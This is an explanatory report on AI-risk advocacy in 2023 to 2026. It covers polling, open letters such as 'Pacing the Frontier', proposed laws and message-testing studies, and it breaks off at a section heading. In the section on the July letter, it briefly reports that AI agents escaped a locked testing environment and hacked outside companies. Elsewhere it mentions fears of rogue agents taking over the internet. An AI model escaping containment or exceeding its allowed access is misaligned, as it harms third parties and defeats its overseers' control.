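# Advocacy and communication on AI risk: how campaigners try to move the public, companies and lawmakers

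## How advocacy is meant to change what the public, companies and governments do

Advocacy on AI risk is organised effort to change what the public, companies or governments think or do about the dangers of artificial intelligence. For years, AI safety researchers did little of it. They wrote mostly for one another and for the few executives and officials they could reach, partly because they feared publicity would speed up the race to build the technology. Since 2023, they and a growing number of allies have campaigned publicly through open letters, books, online video, street protests, draft laws, election spending, report cards on companies, a consumer boycott and lawsuits.

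Campaigners warn mainly of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Many also work on near-term harms, such as lost jobs, harm to children, or the strain data centres put on local power and water, and some work only on those. Campaigners put most of their pressure on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

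The campaigners are a mixed group, as *The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, shows. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, which long treated persuading the public as a distraction, now sends its president on book tours. PauseAI organises protests, and Humans First does political advocacy. Employees of AI companies sign letters or resign in public. Much of the early money and talent came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by quantitative reasoning, and its donors remain important. Some of the same people and ideas also helped to start the AI companies. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, compared this to the three biggest oil companies all having founders who were very worried about climate change. Outsiders who distrust the campaigners' motives often start from these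 shared origins.

### Three routes

One way campaigners try to change the law is by persuading voters. People hear a warning and worry. Some come to care enough that the issue competes with prices or health care when they vote. Political scientists call this salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among the things people weigh when they vote or act. Some then write to a representative, join a protest or switch their vote, which campaigners call mobilisation. Legislators notice and pass a law. A campaign can succeed in making people worry but fail at every later step. Worry is also by far the easiest step to measure, so a campaign's evidence of its own success tends to be a measure of worry.

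Campaigners can also bypass the legislature and put pressure on a company's business. Customers can cancel subscriptions, investors can ask difficult questions, and a court can delay a deal or award damages. Engineers, who are scarce and expensive, can quit or decline to join. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit called GuardRail Now, told Transformer that campaigners have to "make unsafe AI bad for business". This approach doesn't require winning an election and can work within weeks, but it only affects companies that have something to lose from the people who are angry.

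A few experts can also persuade officials directly. They brief a minister, a senator's staff or a regulator, and the official acts because the argument was good or the source credible. This costs little money, and the official hears the argument without intermediaries changing it. But it depends on the official staying in office and interested, and company lobbyists meet the same officials and have more staff.

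Campaigners disagree about how much to rely on the public. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks the movement's best assets are its experts' credibility and most people's vague goodwill towards regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both. Leicht particularly fears that a coalition built on data centres and child safety will win laws on those issues and drop existential risk. Alex McCoy of Humans First answers that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape the result. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI, which supports Leicht's fear about what a mass movement would ask for. Transformer takes the same result as a reason to seek allies, since existential risk might not get onto the agenda without them.

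A popular movement also carries a risk of violence that expert briefings do not. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation. Transformer argues that organising may help prevent such attacks. It points out that climate activists have described the stakes in similarly grave terms for decades with little violence of this kind, arguably because organising gave angry people something else to do. This is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a single comparison.

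### Why a company may do less about safety than it could

A company that sells AI models bears only part of the damage they might do. If a model helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Economists call such a loss an externality and expect companies to spend too little on preventing it. Legal liability makes companies bear some of the loss, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and the harms that worry campaigners most are far larger than that.

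Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose a developer is deciding whether to adopt some safety practice, for instance three months of outside testing before each release. On a purely commercial view, it adopts the practice only if

$$B + qL > K + D$$

*B* is what the company gains from customers and staff who prefer a careful developer. *L* is the penalty it would face if it skipped the practice and something went wrong or a regulator caught it. The chance of that is *q*, so *qL* is the expected penalty the company avoids by adopting the practice. *K* is the direct cost of the practice. *D* is what the company loses by releasing later than its rivals.

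Suppose, with invented figures in millions of dollars, that *B* is 10, *qL* is 5 (say a 5% chance of a 100 million penalty), *K* is 5 and *D* is 40. The left side is 15 and the right side is 45, so the company refuses. The testing is cheap, and the delay accounts for most of the right side. Now suppose a law makes every rival do the same testing. Everyone waits, so nobody gains a lead, and *D* falls to 5, the cost of sales arriving later. The right side is now 10, and the same company with the same values adopts the practice at a profit of 5.

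On the same figures, and with no law, customers and staff would have to raise *B* from 10 to more than 40 to change the company's decision. Lawsuits would have to raise the chance of the 100 million penalty from 5% to more than 35%. A law would only have to bring *D* below 10. This is why so many campaigners who begin by appealing to companies later turn to legislatures, and why an executive can sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act alone. A voluntary commitment, meaning a public safety promise that no law enforces, is a weak substitute, because a company that breaks the promise while the others keep it gets the lead to itself.

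The inequality leaves out several considerations. People who run AI companies may care about safety for its own sake, and some of them think that falling behind would let a less careful developer take the lead, which makes *D* a loss for safety as well as for business. Foreign rivals are a harder problem because a national law may not bind them. *D* might then fall only to 20, and the company would still lose from the rule and have good reason to lobby against it. Opponents of regulation make roughly this argument when they warn about losing ground to China. Regulatory capture is also possible, where rules come to serve the companies they are meant to restrain. A large developer can spread *K* over billions in revenue and a small one cannot, so a large developer may welcome a rule partly because it puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage.

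### Where American opinion stood in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of US adults think AI in the country is developing too quickly, 8% too slowly, and about a quarter at the right pace. For the poll, a joint centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 people from a randomly recruited panel in late September. Eight in ten respondents also wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

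A few days earlier, Quinnipiac University in Connecticut had asked about extinction fairly directly: "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the university ran with its own schools of computing and business, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Campaigners quote the sum, 73%. That figure needs careful reading, because "could potentially" asks only about a possibility, and a person can be somewhat concerned about something they think very unlikely. When the same poll asked people to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing it. The answers on policy seem more reliable. Support for making AI companies meet independent safety standards was 86%, even though the question stated the tradeoff with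 the words "even if it slows down AI development". On pace, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys on AI to see how much the wording of the question affects the answers. Universities or established polling organisations ran all five with randomly selected respondents. The negative side was ahead in every survey, but the size of each side varied a good deal with the wording. The Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited, with "equally" as a middle option; 52% were more concerned, 9% were more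 excited, and 37% chose the middle. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's own daily lives. It offered no middle option, and the positive share was higher, at 34%, against 55% for harm. Ipsos, in a survey for ABC News and the Washington Post, offered extreme answers, and 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society while 2% called it "extremely good". Pew's question also gives a rough trend. Concern outnumbered excitement by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one in 2026, though Pew described AI a little differently in the earlier survey.

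Roser left out polls from opt-in panels, which anyone can join, often for small rewards. In one notorious case an opt-in poll had 20% of Americans under 30 agreeing that the Holocaust is a myth, where Pew got 3% with the same question on a random panel. This matters because campaigners' own polls usually come from such panels. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the one they cite most readily on policy. The institute, a think tank that favours binding rules on advanced AI, wrote the questionnaire itself and put it to 1,007 likely voters over two days in June. Most questions were forced choices between two policies:

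| Choice offered | Share for each side |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
| A temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% to 22% |

One merit of the design is that it shows how soft support for a ban is. The third row shows a majority for a ban, but the second shows that most people chose standards when offered them instead. Support for keeping data centres out of the local area also fell, from 57% to 38%, when the alternative was a data centre with AI safeguards. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, could have published only the ban question and announced a public demand for prohibition, but it published both results.

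Still, the standards option mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control, while the no-regulation option left responsibility for illegal acts with users, so someone who had never thought about the subject could easily choose between them. The institute's most striking figure was 86% support for a guaranteed "off switch" on the most powerful systems. It came from asking people whether they agreed with a statement, a format that reliably inflates agreement, and the statement mentioned no downside to the switch. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. The lower end is probably the better guide to how much support would survive a legislative fight, and it is still a clear majority. Only 16% wanted federal law to bar states from regulating AI, a policy known as preemption.

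The same report's claim that "partisan differences are negligible" holds only for some questions. Democrats and Republicans were five points apart on the off switch but 22 points apart, 76% against 54%, in the AP-NORC poll on whether AI is moving too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), from a September poll for The Economist, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The split looks fairly new. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. The share has since risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. The parties' voters still mostly agree on remedies, but campaigners may lose their bipartisan majorities if worry about AI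 becomes a mark of being a liberal.

Public opinion outside the United States is broadly similar, with some exceptions that matter for treaties. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed each person pairs of invented regulatory proposals whose features varied at random, to measure how much each feature changed the choice. A proposal that put safety first beat one that put innovation first by 12 percentage points, about four times the effect of having governments rather than companies in charge. The preference for safety was weakest in China, where it fell just short of statistical significance. Respondents in five countries preferred international rules to national ones, but those in China preferred national rules and those in the United States had no clear preference. Any treaty would most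 need the agreement of these two countries.

### Why concern alone moves so little

None of these polls asked people to give anything up. A person can tell an interviewer they are "very concerned" without having to act on it, and can be just as concerned about a dozen other things. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask people to rank issues or observe what they do.

By that measure, AI ranked low before the November 2026 midterm elections. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports Gallup polling in which the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked highest. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes another AP-NORC survey, in which the economy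 and living costs came well ahead of AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 74% of likely voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but that is a forecast of other people's priorities and weak evidence of the respondents' own.

A legislator has good reason to care how many voters would change their vote over a law, as well as how many favour it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80,000 of a district's 100,000 voters favour a safety law, but only 500 would change their vote over it. Companies that oppose the law can pay for advertisements, about crime or taxes if need be, that shift 2,000 votes against a legislator who supports it. Supporting the law would then lose the legislator votes overall. That changes only if the 500 grows to several thousand, and raising the 80,000 to 90,000 would make almost no difference.

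The same gap limits consumer pressure. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more fearful about the future. People who dread a product but still use it every day add nothing to *B*. So researchers have begun to test which warnings make people act, as well as which make them worry.

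The best-known political science research on popular but little-noticed causes suggests that public support is often not enough to change policy. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 proposed changes to US policy that pollsters had asked about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether each one happened within four years. They compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income people, the views of high-income people, and the positions of organised interest groups. When all three were included in one statistical model, the affluent and the interest groups had substantial influence and the average citizen had almost none. Changes that 80% of the public favoured happened only about 43% of the time.

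The main objection is that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same things, which makes their separate influence very hard to estimate. *When Do the Rich Win?* (Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, 2017) re-examined the same data and found that the two groups agreed on about 90% of proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle 47%, a gap too small to suggest oligarchy. Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that ordinary people often get what they want, but mainly when the well-off want it too, so these wins don't show that ordinary people have influence.

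The objection probably matters less for AI than for tax policy. Lundgren and Tallberg found that support for regulating AI rises with income and education, although respondents who combined high income, high education and a managerial or professional job favoured safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Rich and middle-income voters are broadly on the same side. The opposition comes from organised business, and the dispute over the 185 proposals does not affect Gilens and Page's finding about interest groups.

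Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) argues that business tends to get its way on issues voters ignore. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, which have large stakes but which almost no voter follows. Company managers mostly got the rules they wanted. Campaign donations mattered less than the managers' lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, who assumed that managers understood the subject best. Culpepper calls this quiet politics. Managers had a much harder time on executive pay, which voters do notice and resent, because politicians could gain by standing up to them.

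AI regulation has most of the features of a quiet issue. It is technical, the companies know far more about their systems than any legislature does, and voters are paying attention to other things. Experts who brief officials are therefore working where companies have the most influence, although a small, credible group can sometimes win there because so few people are watching. Drawing public attention to the issue should weaken the companies' advantage, if Culpepper is right, but campaigners cannot choose which part of it gets that attention. EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of respondents opposed an AI data centre in their own community. A politician seeking votes from public anger about AI would find them first among opponents of data centres, and could satisfy those voters with a zoning rule that does not change how frontier models are tested.

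## Warnings signed by experts and employees, 2023 to 2026

An official who hears one researcher warn about AI cannot easily tell whether other researchers agree. A public statement with many signatures is an easy way to show that they do. Between March 2023 and July 2026, campaigners and company employees published four such statements that drew wide attention.

A signed statement shows the signers, as well as the public, how many others share their concern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of the 100 researchers at a company are worried, but each will speak up only once 20 colleagues have done so. Nobody goes first, and each of the 60 may take the silence to mean that few others are worried. An organiser who collects the names privately and publishes them all at once solves this problem. A long list also protects officials politically, because a senator who proposes a strict law can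 cite hundreds of scientists instead of defending alone what may sound like science fiction.

### What each text asked for

| Text | Request | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments impose a moratorium if they refuse | More than 1,000 early on, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell |
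| One-sentence statement, Center for AI Safety, May 2023 | The world treats the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war | Hundreds of researchers and public figures, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Statement on Superintelligence, Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | More than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right |
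| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | The US government supports international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development | More than 1,100 AI company employees on the first day |

The pause letter was several paragraphs long and raised propaganda, the automation of jobs and the loss of control of civilisation (copy on Longterm Wiki). Each of these gave somebody a reason not to sign. If each of five claims puts off a fifth of potential signers, and the objections are independent, about a third can accept the whole text (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), compared with four fifths for a text with one claim.

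This effect is hard to see in signature totals, because anyone could sign the Future of Life Institute's texts online, while the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, was selective about whom it listed. It is clearer from who signed. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the one-sentence statement, though none of them had signed the pause letter.

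The statement also required nothing specific of its signers. It set no deadline and didn't say who had to act, so people who wanted a worldwide ban could sign it alongside executives who intended to keep training larger models. An official could tell from the list that the signers took extinction seriously, but not which laws any of them would support.

The organisers of "Pacing the Frontier" won similarly broad support for a longer text by wording it carefully. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies three choices that mattered: the signers asked for preparation rather than action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigners had written "pause", and did not spell out the existential threat. This allowed Leo Gao of OpenAI, who thinks humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive, to sign alongside his colleague Dean Ball, who does not know whether a slowdown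 will ever be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that the signers disagree with one another.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on the first day, when it had 1,134 entries, including 533 from employees of Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026). Mowshowitz quotes a rough calculation, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. The letter is therefore weak evidence about the typical employee's views, but much better evidence about those of senior people, since the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division all signed. Anthropic's large share also needs some discounting,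 because its chief executive had signed and employees there did not risk displeasing him by doing the same.

### What followed, and what only came later

No leading developer announced a six-month pause in 2023, and Musk started a new AI company, xAI, that year. The pause letter's clearest effect on lawmaking came three years later, in March 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law on AI's dangers. According to a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, the bill's opening cites both the pause letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes the pause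 letter and includes recent remarks by Musk, Hassabis and Amodei. Hassabis and Amodei had said they would support slowing down if others did too. Sanders was using the signatures as political cover, as campaigners hope officials will. But the Senate sent the bill to a committee, and the signatures did not win it a majority.

The effect of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement is harder to judge. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, was already interested in AI risk and had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei about it six days before the statement came out. He responded publicly when it appeared, and in November 2023 he hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The statement may have made the summit easier to justify.

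"Pacing the Frontier" had some quick, traceable effects. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within a day. IFP, a Washington think tank, opened a policy report with the letter and recommended that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on automated AI research, which is close to what the signers had asked for. In early September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called for coordinated efforts to "pace the frontier of AI development" in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026). The phrase matches the July letter's, but the legislators gave a different reason for writing, that AI models had been going rogue.

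The July letter's influence is hard to judge because officials would have had reason to discuss a slowdown that summer without it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that on 21 July, a week before the letter appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. One was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In June, Anthropic had also called for a globally coordinated way to pause. The letter probably did more to determine officials' wording and to show that employees of rival companies would support the same request.

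### The right to warn

Employees' warnings are more useful when they can say what they know, and for much of this period many could not. In spring 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. That June, thirteen people, most of them current or former OpenAI employees, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* covers their complaint that AI companies stifle criticism and have retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

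The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism, to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts, and to promise not to punish anyone who went public after that process had failed. OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from the agreements in May, under pressure from the press, so the letter did not cause that change. California's 2025 law on frontier developers protects employees who report catastrophic risks. The letter had publicized the idea, though legislators had other sources for it.

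Two of the thirteen, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, also signed "Pacing the Frontier" under their own names. Signing had become much safer by then, at least when management liked the text, but nearly a quarter of the people on akrolsmir's copy of the list (267 of 1,134) still withheld their names.

### From the letter to an outline for a law

Jacob Coxon of Anthropic signed the July letter by name and resigned in September with a public warning about AI. Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay whose title, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, came almost word for word from the letter. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reports that Amodei fears a swarm of rogue AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to slow down. So did Musk, whose company sells Anthropic data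 centre capacity.

Under Amodei's plan, developers would give outside inspectors, called "embedded evaluators", roughly the access of an employee to check whether the developers kept their safety commitments. Democratic governments and the industry would jointly govern the pace of development. The United States would seek to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

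The White House responded with a voluntary accord, which President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The companies were already taking some of these steps, and the text mentions future laws only as something that "may make sense".

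On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation based on risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government control over the pace of frontier development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the speed limit as a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to help build the next one.

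A fixed wait would slow the production of new models only a little at an ordinary pace, but a great deal during the kind of runaway acceleration that the July signers feared. If a developer produces a new model every 365 days, adding 90 days reduces the number of models per year by about 20%. If AI researchers have cut the interval to 30 days, the same wait reduces it by 75%. These figures assume that developers cannot use the waiting time to prepare the next model by other means, and a regulator would have to enforce that.

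Other company heads spoke up within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Hassabis backed a call by Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control. But VandeHei and Allen note that no new laws had passed eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found little enthusiasm outside Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks the prospects for legislation may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, though the White House may still resist.

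David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the November plan regulatory capture, arguing that the fixed costs of audits and evaluators could cripple small companies. He expects businesses to run many small custom models. The concern is reasonable, and a legislature can address much of it by exempting companies below a certain size, as California did. But the exemption has a drawback because, as VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

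Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that each of the September proposals suits Anthropic, which already does most of what it wants the government to require. He is particularly sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the power of the state behind them. He argues that an evaluator who works inside Anthropic and earns a fifth of what its engineers earn will sooner or later apply for a job there, and he draws a comparison with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. Amodei's November outline partly addresses this objection, since it would write evaluators into law and let the government block training or releases. But the objection depends heavily on who would pay the evaluators, and the outline gives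 too little detail about that.

### Stop, pace or lead

Almost everyone who signed these texts accepts that competition makes developers less careful. They disagree about the remedy.

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules in place. The bill goes further than the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers would lift their ban once scientists and the public were satisfied.

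Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a strong case for stopping in a critique of the July letter that Mowshowitz reprints. Soares says some experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20% and others above 90%. If engineers disagreed that much about a bridge's safety, Soares argues, the authorities would close it at once without waiting for the pessimists to win the argument. Soares also doubts that the "security measures" and "oversight" the signers hoped to buy time for would hold back a machine that keeps making itself smarter.

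Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are large, and it can be built safely. The first reason is the strongest, but it also counts against pacing, since any American slowdown gives Chinese developers time to catch up. A 90-day wait puts a limited part of the American lead at risk, while a permanent ban gives up all of it unless China agrees to one too. The bill would partly address this by directing the United States to seek international agreements, but the American ban would not wait for them.

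The bill's definition of superintelligence is a more immediate problem. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A court could quite plausibly find that this covers models already on sale in 2026. Supporters of a ban may not mind, but a legislator who wants only to prevent a future system would be voting for a much broader ban.

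Others want the law to control the pace of AI development. Regulators can tighten the limits as evidence comes in, so these advocates do not need to know today how dangerous the next model will be. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early version of the idea, tied pauses to the results of safety tests, unlike the 2023 calls for a moratorium. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A delay may also be more useful now than it used to be. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz used to think a delay pointless, but changed their mind after seeing how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers.

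Advocates of stopping can answer that a regulator must recognise the danger before a model becomes able to hide it, and that nobody has shown how to do this reliably. They can also point to the accord of 29 September, in which a demand for pacing quickly became a promise by companies to regulate themselves. Still, pacing is much closer than stopping to what voters say they want. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, most people chose mandatory safety standards over a temporary ban.

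The remaining approach is to help the most responsible developer lead the field, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic applies the same idea to countries, arguing that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states to shape the rules.

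Amodei admits the main difficulty, that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds them up. Recruits and customers can push a company to publish its test results, because publishing takes little effort. They are much less likely to be able to make it wait three months while competitors release new models, for the reasons given earlier about what a company loses by delaying. Amodei seems to have reached a similar view. Anthropic still wants to lead, but he now writes of the wait and the audits, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

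### Whether the warnings are advertising

A company that warns its product could threaten civilisation is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. Karpf notes that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors it could address a market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Quartz read an earlier Amodei warning as partly a positioning statement. According to Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, Sacks went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. Coxon had already expressed the concern by signing the July letter about six weeks before resigning, although others could still have helped with the timing.

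Many of the warnings come from people with nothing to sell, which suggests that the warnings are not mainly advertising. Bengio and Russell sell no frontier models, and neither do most of the people who signed the Statement on Superintelligence. The 267 anonymous signers of the July letter gained no publicity, though they did make their employers' technology sound formidable. Companies also don't usually advertise a product by having staff tell reporters it is unsafe to sell, and VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' strongest internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones.

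Good advertising should also do the advertiser little harm, and here the evidence is mixed. By Amodei's account, Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks. That is a real setback in a fast race, but a small one for a company with such large ambitions. The political harm may be greater, and AI leaders concerned only with marketing would probably have said less. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that Washington has begun to see the current AI leaders as a "monumental political liability".

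Advertising explains little of what the independent experts signed, though it may explain some of how the companies time and phrase their warnings. Self-interest seems to have more influence on what the companies ask for. On the day of Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy asked the government to require testing of frontier models and to block sales of advanced chips to China. The testing would bind Anthropic, while the chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let a federal law override state rules on the specific safety functions that law covers, which would also spare the company from following several sets of rules. Anthropic also paid for political campaigning in the 2026 elections. It may well believe that all the measures it asked for would make AI safer, but a legislator who accepts the warning can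 still ask who would bear the burden of each one.

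## Experiments on which warnings change minds and lead people to act

Open letters work best on readers who recognise the signatories. Most voters have never heard of Yoshua Bengio, so a campaigner who wants them to write to a senator has to choose a subject they care about, such as extinction, jobs, children or the local electricity bill. Until late 2025 campaigners mostly guessed which subjects would work, but several groups have since tested warnings on the public. The results are discouraging for anyone hoping to build a popular movement on extinction alone, although the evidence is weaker than it appears in the summaries that circulate among campaigners.

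Some of these studies measure whether a warning changes what people believe or fear, and others try to measure whether it makes them act.

### Choosing among eighteen messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which short messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. They tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans over two days in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

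They used a polling technique called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw a different random set of four of the 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling.

Suppose one screen shows a message about jobs, one about children, one about weapons and one about extinction, and a respondent picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. Those two clicks reveal that the respondent puts jobs ahead of the other three messages and puts both children and weapons ahead of extinction. That settles five of the six possible comparisons. Only the order of children and weapons remains unknown, and later screens can fill it in. Across the whole survey each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score one is

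$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times picked as most} - \text{times picked as least}}{\text{times shown}}$$

As an invented example, a message shown 3,500 times, picked as most compelling 1,225 times and as least compelling 525 times, would score 0.2. MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message out of ten because it makes them choose between messages. When asked for ratings, many people give every message an eight.

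Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also scored very well. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle. Respondents more often picked messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk had the lowest average. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six.

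MaxDiff cannot establish Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public". It ranks messages against one another but doesn't measure how much more effective one is than another in practice. Every screen produces one winner and one loser, so the scores average zero however persuasive the messages are as a group. Suppose a message about jobs would get 30% of people to sign a petition, a message about extinction would get 29%, and everyone could tell which was slightly better. The extinction message would lose to the jobs message on every screen, though a campaigner who used it would get almost as many signatures. A message could also rank first even if it led nobody to act.

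Respondents in this test also didn't sign or write anything. They only judged which sentence they found compelling, and people are not very good at predicting what will get them to act. Each theme had three messages, so one weak message could pull down the theme's average a lot. This happened to mental health, where a line about an AI therapist who made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore" scored very badly. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero.

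The study's sponsors had a stake in its results. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, and their co-authors work for the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. These affiliations don't make the ranking wrong, but the paper reads partly as a case for a strategy, and its conclusions go beyond what its data support.

### A trial with a real petition

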